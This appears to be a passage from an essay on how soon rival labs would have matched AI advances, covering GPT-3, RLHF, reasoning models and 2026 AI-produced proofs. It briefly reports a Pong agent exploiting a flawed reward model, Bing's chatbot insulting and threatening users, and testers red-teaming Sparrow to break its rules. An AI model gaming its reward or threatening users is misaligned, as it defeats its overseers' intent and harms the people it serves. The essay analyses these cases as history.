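The weighted average is 11 months. The methods give such different estimates that the average depends mostly on the weights, which Cottier chose by judgement. He lowered it to six months, with a range of 1 to 18, as his best guess of how much GPT-3 sped up work at DeepMind and Google. He uses the same six months for how long anyone else would have taken to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it if OpenAI had not published.

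A six-month gap is too long for the scaling laws, since most of the regularity was already public, but it looks too short for GPT-3. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after GPT-3 came out. If GPT-3 had sped DeepMind up by six months, Gopher would otherwise have been ready around June 2021, about 13 months after GPT-3's actual release. The gap would be only six months if another laboratory had built a comparable model sooner, and there is no sign that one would have.

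The growth of other companies' models gives a similar date. Nvidia's model with 8 billion weights appeared by September 2019, and Microsoft's with 17 billion in February 2020, so the size of the largest model outside OpenAI roughly doubled in five months. At that pace it would have reached 175 billion in the middle of 2021. Growing by successive doublings needs much less conviction than Branwen supposed, because a company can justify each doubling by the results of the last one. But the companies might have stopped before reaching 175 billion. Branwen admits that before GPT-3 he took these intermediate models' results as a sign of shrinking returns to scale, and a manager could have concluded from the same results that the next doubling wasn't worth the money.

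A reasonable estimate of the delay is therefore about a year if OpenAI had built everything except GPT-3. The delay would probably have been longer if OpenAI had never worked on language models, because Nvidia based its 8-billion-weight model on GPT-2, and Microsoft and others later used Nvidia's software.

Outsiders might have waited longer still to find out what such a model could do. Many researchers dismissed the GPT-3 paper at first, and Branwen recalls that opinion changed over the following months as people with access to the model shared its output. DeepMind gave the public no access to Gopher. If it had trained the first model of this kind in mid-2021 and kept it private for a year, as it did with Gopher, the rest of the field would have learned of it two years after GPT-3.

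## Learning from human preferences

GPT-3 could continue almost any text, but it often failed to do what people asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with a list of other stories to write. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the answers people prefer, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT.

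The researchers who led this work at OpenAI were trying to make AI safer. If others would soon have done the same work, they hardly sped up AI. If nobody else was close, they may have helped set off the investment boom that followed ChatGPT.

### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and adjusts itself to earn more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for how helpful an answer is. Training also takes far too many attempts for a person to score each one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer.

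1. The language model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one or ranks them.
2. The reward model learns to score the preferred answers above the others.
3. The language model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted their reward model with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has a score of a and answer B has a score of b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

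eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If a is 2 and b is 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Training then adjusts the scores towards the person's actual choice. The gap between the scores widens a little if the person picked A, but shrinks by almost three times as much if they picked B, because the prediction was further off. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

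Reward models make mistakes, and training can exploit them. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. Their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against this sort of thing by subtracting a penalty when the new model strayed from the one they had started with:

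reward = r − β ln(p / p₀)

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, p is the new model's probability of giving it, p₀ is the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer scores 2 and the new model is 100 times as likely as the starting model to give it. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 and the reward falls to 1.54.

### Forerunners and the 2017 paper

People had been training programs with human judgements for years. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) traces the practice back to the 1990s, when researchers built a program that could take advice written in a programming language. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, in which people scored a program's actions and a reward model learned from the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes TAMER as one of the first methods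 similar to modern RLHF.

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag soon replaced scores with comparisons, asking people which of two complete attempts at a task was better. In 2012 Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues published a formal framework for learning from preferences, and Aaron Wilson and colleagues proposed comparing short stretches of behaviour. By 2017 there was enough of this research for Christian Wirth, Fürnkranz and others to write a 46-page survey, later cited in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). These researchers worked in mainstream machine learning and had no particular connection to AI safety.

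Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's, but they applied it at a larger scale. Akrour's group had worked on small problems and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Wilson's group had tested its method on simulated people. Christiano and colleagues used deep networks, and they paid contractors to compare video clips one or two seconds long. With 700 comparisons, they nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, they taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward formula. Atari games were harder, and with human feedback their program never got past the first level of Qbert.

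They also showed that human judgement was affordable. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of compute for the same experiment. Christiano later recalled that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training with expensive human evaluations was impractical.

Stone and others would probably have taken this step without the 2017 paper. They published a version of TAMER with deep networks about a year after it. They had the paper to learn from, but Stone had been working on the problem since at least 2008, and deep reinforcement learning was already popular.

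### From video games to assistants

Christiano tried the method on a small LSTM language model in mid-2017, but the results did not look promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI at about that time, then started a larger team. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the team's first results. The team could make a model write in a more positive or more descriptive style with very little human data, but its summarisers were only "smart copiers" of the original text. A follow-up in 2020 produced much better summaries.

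Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. For each of many other requests, the contractors ranked four to nine answers. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was an efficient way to collect them.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They were judging how well each model did what customers had asked, which GPT-3's training had never rewarded, so their preference doesn't show that the small model knew more. Still, the improvement was large for the compute it took. Tuning even the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

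Two similar systems followed within months. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) described an assistant from Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff. Testers chose between two answers at each turn of a conversation, and the researchers retrained the model roughly every week. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, September 2022) described DeepMind's Sparrow, which had 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice. Testers tried to make it break them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.

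A historian could easily count these as a multiple, with three companies reaching much the same result in about six months.

### The Christiano–Habryka dispute

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He believed the simplest plausible way to make advanced AI safe was to train it on people's judgments of its behavior. He expected this approach to have serious problems with more capable systems, but thought researchers needed a working basic version before they could study or fix those problems.

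Paul Christiano denied that his work on RLHF had sped up AI by much. He argued that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. He thought it was "increasingly overdetermined" that somebody would do it. In a footnote added later, he made a wild guess that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

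Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared, disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He thought ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

He also denied that the work was overdetermined. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other laboratory focused on advancing AI had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which he discounted because it had many of the same people. The interval was actually two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

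Christiano replied that OpenAI had improved its underlying models considerably in that time. ChatGPT was also free, easy to use, and designed for conversation, and it revealed progress that the public had not noticed. He expected that the public would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 anyway. He named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as a likely replacement. He thought Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, would have done this or something equally good. Habryka was unimpressed because he thought Schulman was also motivated by safety.

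Schulman is a good candidate for who would have developed RLHF at OpenAI without Christiano, but he is not evidence that the field would have developed it without OpenAI. Either way, Habryka was right to ask for evidence of an RLHF team elsewhere with no close ties to Christiano's.

### Shared staff

DeepMind's Sparrow was connected to OpenAI, although it looks like a counterexample that Habryka overlooked. Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on language models, had moved to DeepMind and was one of Sparrow's three supervisors. The author lists of the main papers show how closely all three systems were connected.

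| Researcher | 2017 paper | 2019 paper | System in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Yes | InstructGPT |
| Jan Leike | Yes | No | InstructGPT |
| Jeff Wu | No | Yes | InstructGPT |
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes | Anthropic's assistant |
| Tom Brown | Yes | Yes | Anthropic's assistant |
| Geoffrey Irving | No | Yes | Sparrow |

Five of the eight people who wrote the 2019 paper helped build one of these systems, and between them they worked at all three companies. Amanda Askell co-wrote both the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's. The groups also read each other's drafts. Bai and colleagues thanked Christiano, Leike, Wu and another InstructGPT author for their comments. Glaese and colleagues thanked Deep Ganguli of Anthropic and borrowed Anthropic's goals of being helpful, honest and harmless.

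Shared staff weaken the case for independence more than shared reading does. If three unconnected teams had read the same paper, the other two could have continued after one was removed. But if the same few people trained or founded all three teams, removing those people early enough could have prevented all three systems. InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow are therefore closer to one discovery than to three when estimating how long progress could have been delayed.

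Google and Meta provide a better test. Google's chatbot LaMDA, described in January 2022, learned from human ratings, but only through supervised learning and by ranking possible answers. Meta's BlenderBot 3, released that August, didn't use reinforcement learning either. Both companies had the money and the skills, and the OpenAI papers had been public for years. They may not have seen how useful RLHF would be, or may have thought simpler methods were good enough. Either way, neither company seems to have been about to overtake OpenAI.

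Academic researchers were closer to having the idea. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier uses of human feedback as a reward in translation and dialogue. In September 2019, the same month as the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, Florian Böhm and colleagues, several of them at the Technical University of Darmstadt, published a summariser trained on a reward learned from human ratings. Neither group could have started from the other's paper, so using learned human preferences to train a summariser was a simultaneous invention. But the Darmstadt group did not have GPT-3 to try it on, and OpenAI did not publish the model's weights, so an outside group could not simply have repeated the InstructGPT work.

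### Simpler methods

A runner-up would have mattered less if another method did the same job. The main alternative is instruction tuning, which trains a language model to imitate good answers to a wide range of requests, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Google's FLAN and T0, from a collaboration led by Hugging Face, both appeared in 2021 and used existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with several versions of GPT-3, all with 175 billion weights. In each comparison, a score of 50% would mean that people liked the two models equally.

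| Alternative | Share of comparisons InstructGPT won |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0's tasks | 79% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 tuned on the contractors' own answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 with a good prompt | 71% |

The last two results are fairly good for such simple methods. To find the prompt, two of the researchers held a contest in which each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3. FLAN and T0 were at a disadvantage because many of their tasks were classification or short-answer questions, while more than half of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. A company could have fixed that by paying people to write better examples.

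In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) also found that a prompt worked surprisingly well. Theirs contained 14 invented conversations, and their models often avoided harmful behaviour even though none of the conversations included a refusal. But learning from preferences clearly beat imitation when answers varied in quality, as summaries do. It was no better when answers were simply right or wrong. RLHF should therefore have the largest advantage in open-ended writing, which OpenAI's customers mostly wanted.

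OpenAI also used an intermediate method. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model answers that people had rated highest, and used full RLHF only for its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano thought the difference between the two was modest. One commenter who used the models most days noticed a much bigger improvement between GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 than between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Another had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, with poor results, and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. These impressions don't isolate the effect of RLHF well, because the models may also have differed in their data and text-davinci-002 still depended on human ratings.

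A company can lose more from a few terrible answers than it gains from many slightly better ones, so average quality may be the wrong thing to compare. The chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023 sometimes insulted and threatened users. Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, RLHF was the difference between a product a company could sell and one it could not. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the training badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Bing is weak evidence for either side because so little is known about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

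Sparrow is better evidence. Testers trying to make it break a rule succeeded in only 8% of conversations, much less often than with versions that relied on prompting or supervised learning. So RLHF does seem to have helped most with the failures that would worry a large company.

### How much time it saved

Habryka and Christiano ended up closer than they had started. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that and guessed it would bring AGI forward by a week or two. His estimate for ChatGPT's release as a whole was one to four weeks. Habryka's was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money would go to research aimed more directly at AGI. He believed half of that, or four to eight weeks, was due to RLHF. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half,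 after a report in the same discussion that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

These numbers are guesses about AGI, which a late chatbot would affect much less than it would affect the chatbot market. The delay to RLHF itself would probably have been longer. Without the OpenAI group and the people who left it for Anthropic and DeepMind, developers might have started using RLHF on large language models one or two years later, given that Google and Meta had not adopted it by mid-2022. But a company could have released a popular chatbot before then by using instruction tuning and human ratings. That chatbot would have been less reliable and probably harder to control, but it might have arrived only some months late.

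The early start in 2017 also saved less time than it seems. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard tests but raised those of models with 13 billion parameters or more, which hardly existed before 2020. A runner-up therefore had several years to find the method before the delay would have mattered much. Christiano considered a similar point the best argument against the value of his own work. Most of the more ambitious research he had hoped to build on RLHF did not work well on models the size of GPT-3, so he could have waited for others to develop the basic method.

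In response to Christiano's defence, one commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work did no harm but also no good. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, even if somebody would have done it eventually. That is right, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. An extra year of RLHF gave safety researchers a year to study its failures and gave companies a year of more useful products.

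Christiano thought there was a stronger case that safety researchers had sped up AI by helping to train large language models. Brown and Amodei, who worked on both the 2017 and 2019 papers, were also listed first and last on the GPT-3 paper. If no one motivated by safety had joined OpenAI, the company might have produced neither RLHF nor GPT-3, which was probably about a year ahead of its nearest rival.

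## Reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, often at great length, before answering. Its training mostly rewards correct answers, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people like. OpenAI released a preview of the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and four other companies released their own within about four months. These gaps are much shorter than the one after GPT-3, but all four companies knew that OpenAI had succeeded before they released their models.

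### How the training works

A transformer does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, whether the question is easy or hard. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more arithmetic before it answers and build on what it has already written. It learns during training to use these steps well.

1. The model writes several different solutions to the same problem.
2. A program checks each result, by comparing a number with the known answer or by running computer code against a set of tests.
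3. Training makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

Nobody has to judge the reasoning itself. In a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in February 2024, each solution gets a score of

A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt scores 1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. If all four fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing.

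The starting model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally. A model that succeeds 15% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while one that succeeds once in a thousand times has a 1.6% chance. Much weaker language models would have learned little this way, but by 2024 several companies had models that were good enough. Like cheap graphics processors in 2011, better starting models made the same advance possible for several groups at once.

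According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, o1's results kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI model of the time, solved about 12%.

### From chain of thought to R1

Most of the techniques behind reasoning models had been public for years. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, which means showing a model a few worked solutions before asking it a question. Eight worked solutions raised the score of PaLM, Google's largest model, from 18% to 57% on school arithmetic problems. In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR. They had a model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that led to right answers, trained the model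 on it and repeated the process. When the model failed, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it.

STaR only imitated successes. In January 2024 a group at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published ReFT, a method that used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. The core of o1's method was therefore public eight months before o1. The goal was not secret either. In its introduction to the interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital calls the combination of language models and this kind of reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories.

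| Reasoning model | Maker | Released | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 10 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 14 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 19 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 19 |

The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, also published a version of the training in November 2024. *Tulu 3* (2024) calls it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the name the field now uses. But the institute used it as the final stage of training a general assistant, and it raised mathematics scores by only a few points. On that result alone, the method looked useful but minor.

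DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese company, published full descriptions of their models on the same day.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text | Text and images |
| Before reinforcement learning | Thousands of example solutions | A small set of long example solutions |
| Checking mathematics | Fixed rules | Partly a network that compares answers |
| Long solutions | No penalty | A penalty for excess length |
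| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 77.5% |
| MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming | Better than 96% of people | Better than 94% of people |

DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, without example solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, explains that DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added example solutions and a reward for sticking to one language. It then had the model write many more solutions, kept the best, and trained on a total of about 800,000 examples. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded answers that people would prefer.

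Both companies also left out a search through branching possibilities, like a chess program's, and a second network to grade every step, though many people had expected a reasoning model to need one or the other. DeepSeek tried both without success, and Moonshot reported good results without either. Neither company could have started from the other's paper, so R1 and Kimi k1.5 were probably independent of each other, though not of o1, which both companies used as the model to match.

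### What o1 gave away

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users and showed them a summary instead, partly to protect its lead. But its announcement revealed to competitors that the model reasoned in a chain of thought, that it had learned to do so through reinforcement learning, and that the gains continued with scale. *o1 a technical primer*, an outsider's attempt to work out the method, concluded that o1 used no explicit search and that OpenAI had taken the simplest possible route.

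Knowing that something works can be more valuable than knowing how it works. Suppose success is worth $50 million to a company and an attempt costs $5 million. If the company thinks the attempt has a 5% chance of working, the expected value is $2.5 million, which is less than the cost, so the company should do something else. If a rival's success raises that chance to 50%, the expected value rises to $25 million and the project becomes easy to approve, even though the company has learned nothing about the method.

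Flood Sung, who worked on Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, wrote after its release that a colleague had found more than a year earlier that long written reasoning helped a small model with arithmetic. According to Sung, Moonshot gave priority to other work until o1 appeared, largely because long answers were expensive.

DeepSeek has a better claim to have already been working toward a reasoning model. Besides the scoring method of February 2024, it had published a theorem-proving model in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. That model was rewarded whenever its proof passed a check in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Google DeepMind had announced a similar system in July. DeepSeek only had to apply the same idea to ordinary written solutions. But the dates don't show that it would have done this that autumn without o1. By DeepSeek's account, R1-Zero's training run took about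 eight days, so ten weeks was enough time for it to have started after OpenAI's announcement.

The run was also cheap. DeepSeek put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the final training run of the model it started from. Dozens of organisations could have afforded this experiment, whereas GPT-3's imitators had to find millions of dollars for an idea that many of them distrusted. Within days of R1's release, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect for about $30, using a small model and a simple number game.

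Without o1, a public reasoning model might have arrived, at a guess, six months to a year later. DeepSeek and DeepMind were very close to one by the summer of 2024, which suggests a shorter delay. But STaR had been public for more than two years by then, and nobody outside OpenAI had shown how far the idea could go, so the delay could also have been longer.

### Training on a rival's outputs

A company can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek tested this with an Alibaba model that has 32 billion weights. After the same sort of reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, the model scored 47% on the AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate R1's solutions, it scored 72.6%.

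A distilled model is derived from the leader's model, so it does not count as a runner-up when estimating how much later the advance would have come without the leader. It may still appear within a month of the leader's model and do the same job.

DeepSeek denies that R1 learned to reason by copying OpenAI's models. It says it did not deliberately train R1's base model on their outputs, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also repeated the reinforcement learning on a small Alibaba model released before o1, and that model improved sharply too. Copying o1's reasoning would have been difficult because OpenAI hid the full version. R1 may still have benefited from the answers of OpenAI's ordinary models, but those answers would not have taught it to reason for thousands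 of words.

The American government has since made much broader accusations. On 8 September 2026 three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported that month. In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

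If the official is right, the short gaps of 2026 are weak evidence of how fast Chinese companies would have progressed without American ones. The accusation is less relevant to late 2024, when there was hardly any visible reasoning to copy.

### Gold medals at the 2025 olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced, two days apart, that their models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit and scored 35 points out of 42.

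The scoring and difficulty of the problems make the matching scores less surprising. Each of the six problems is worth seven points, and the last was far harder than the others, so any very good entrant was likely to solve five and score 35. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) notes that several AI models solved five problems that summer.

The dates match because the contest is held once a year. A DeepMind system had scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, though it needed up to three days for some problems. A laboratory that became good enough for gold in August 2024 would have had to wait for the 2025 contest to show it, as would one that reached that level the week before. The gap between OpenAI and DeepMind could therefore have been anything from nothing to most of a year.

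### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

Unlike exams, research problems have no set date, so it is more informative when two labs solve one at nearly the same time. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later.

The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into one number. If the rows are (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger table, each product takes one entry from every row and every column, so a table of 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that takes roughly n³ steps for n rows. Valiant conjectured that no combination of additions and multiplications gives a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

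Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof puts the number of steps at no less than about

e^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. Any polynomial, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰, can be written as e^(k log n) with a fixed k. Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for every k, no polynomial number of steps is enough. OpenAI's proof has the same form with 5/4 in place of 4/3, a slightly weaker bound. These are the other differences, mostly from 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet:

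| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Released, Beijing time, 24 November | 05:43 | 09:30 |
| Length of paper | 70 pages | 30 pages |
| Computer-checked proof in Lean | 73,000 lines | 440,000 lines |
| Calculations that only approximate the permanent | Not mentioned | Covered in the paper |

Opinions differ on how closely the methods match. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought from a first look that they were similar, because both proofs use a difficult compression step and finish with diagonalisation. Diagonalisation builds something that differs from every item on a list. Given a list of infinitely long decimals, for example, one can write a decimal that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it can't be on the list. 新智元 describes the routes as different. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*,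 a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, writes that the proofs share some ideas but differ at several key steps.

Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, the best-known approach, which mathematicians had pursued since 2001 with this problem in mind. Both models instead ended up using the same technique, an old one.

OpenAI almost certainly had its proof before Anthropic published. Its agents had needed 88 hours for another famous problem that September, so it is hard to believe that they found this proof and wrote 440,000 lines of Lean in under four hours. OpenAI dates the result to 6 November in its log but has given no evidence for that date. If the date is right, OpenAI held the proof for 17 days and published only after Anthropic did. The true gap between the two results could then be weeks, with either company first.

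The two companies also drew on shared material. Anthropic's paper cites an OpenAI manuscript among its hundred or more references. OpenAI had already published new lower bounds for the permanent, which it lists in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Some of OpenAI's results were therefore available to Anthropic's model, though no sign has emerged that either company saw the other's proof.

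Two teams posted the same result about unclonable encryption on 23 July 2026, three hours and eighteen minutes apart. Unclonable encryption encodes messages in quantum states that nobody can copy perfectly. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that the teams worked separately, but from the same talk and with the same AI model. According to Scientific American, both credited the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, with the central idea. As with Jones and the knot polynomial, the shared source was probably much harder to replace than either team.

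Anthropic and OpenAI have separate models, so removing either company would still have left the other's proof. That makes VP ≠ VNP a much better example of simultaneous invention than unclonable encryption. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that on 26 October both companies had also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain puzzles. Two such coincidences in a month suggest that the companies had similar abilities in this field by late 2026, and that each watches the other when deciding what to attempt and when to publish.

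### The Navier–Stokes rumour

The other famous problem, which took 88 hours, shows that a rumour can be enough to start a company working on a problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and whether their solutions can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI says it began work on 1 September 2026 after its researchers heard rumours that two of the seven had been solved. It used an unreleased model on the remaining problems, with about 10,000 agents and a budget in the millions of dollars. By 5 September it had a proof that a breakdown can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

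Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same question for about a year with the help of several companies' models. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives both sides' dates. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge obtained key results for the simpler Euler equations on 15 August, and that he contacted OpenAI on 3 September because he had heard it knew of their progress. Scientific American reports his allegation that OpenAI then adopted the method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI replies that its agents had started two days before he contacted it. The method, which introduces an outside force, came from published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

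Even on OpenAI's account, its proof was not fully independent, because a rumour of success prompted the attempt. If the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, it was exaggerated, since they had not yet solved the full problem. It still persuaded OpenAI to spend millions of dollars within days. A runner-up like this has the ability to make the discovery but perhaps not the inclination, and the four days OpenAI took do not show how long it would otherwise have waited to try.

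### Results from one laboratory

Some of the biggest results have only one known discoverer so far. Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They worked on it from 6 October to 16 November 2026, and Anthropic published the proof on 20 November. OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in papers dated 4 December, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The conjecture held that any space matching the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, and OpenAI's model constructed spaces that match it continuously but not smoothly.

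By 5 December, too little time had passed to conclude that these results depended more on their discoverers than VP ≠ VNP did on its own. The Riemann proof had been public for 15 days and the Poincaré papers for one. If another laboratory had been, on average, three months from proving the Riemann hypothesis and had kept working after the proof was published, it would have had only a 15% chance of finishing in those 15 days under the race model.

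A company would probably abandon a project if a rival published the result first. Such cases, Merton's forestalled multiples, are even harder to detect now because companies' unfinished attempts are recorded only in private logs. OpenAI published its proof of VP ≠ VNP only hours after Anthropic's. If OpenAI had been a month from finishing, it might have dropped the project, and VP ≠ VNP would now look like a singleton too.

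In September, OpenAI tried its model on the remaining Millennium Prize problems, presumably including the Riemann hypothesis, and no proof of the hypothesis followed. That suggests OpenAI was not ready to prove it then, but a few days of trying is a poor test, since Claude needed 41 days with a mathematician guiding it.

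## What the cases share, and what removing one lab would change

This table compares the six advances. The gap is the likely wait for something that could have done the same job. Most of the figures are rough estimates.

| Advance | Closest runner-up | Gap | Independent? | What was scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 1986 | Yann LeCun and David Parker | None for the method, 1 to 3 years for a persuasive demonstration | Apparently | Convincing experiments |
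| Deep networks on graphics processors, 2012 | The Lugano group, LeCun's team, Google | 1 to 2 years | Mostly | Labelled photographs, and belief in bigger networks |
| The transformer, 2017 | Facebook's ConvS2S, a substitute | 1 to 2 years for the same design | Yes | Persistence after mediocre early results |
| Scaling laws and GPT-3, 2020 | Baidu for the laws, DeepMind for the model | None for the laws, about a year for the model | Baidu yes, DeepMind no | Willingness to pay |
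| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), 2022 | A Darmstadt group for the idea, Google or Meta for a large model | None for the idea, 1 to 2 years for a large model | Darmstadt yes | Large models, and people who wanted to try it on them |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | DeepSeek and Google DeepMind | 10 weeks in fact, perhaps 6 to 12 months without o1 | No | Evidence that the method would scale |

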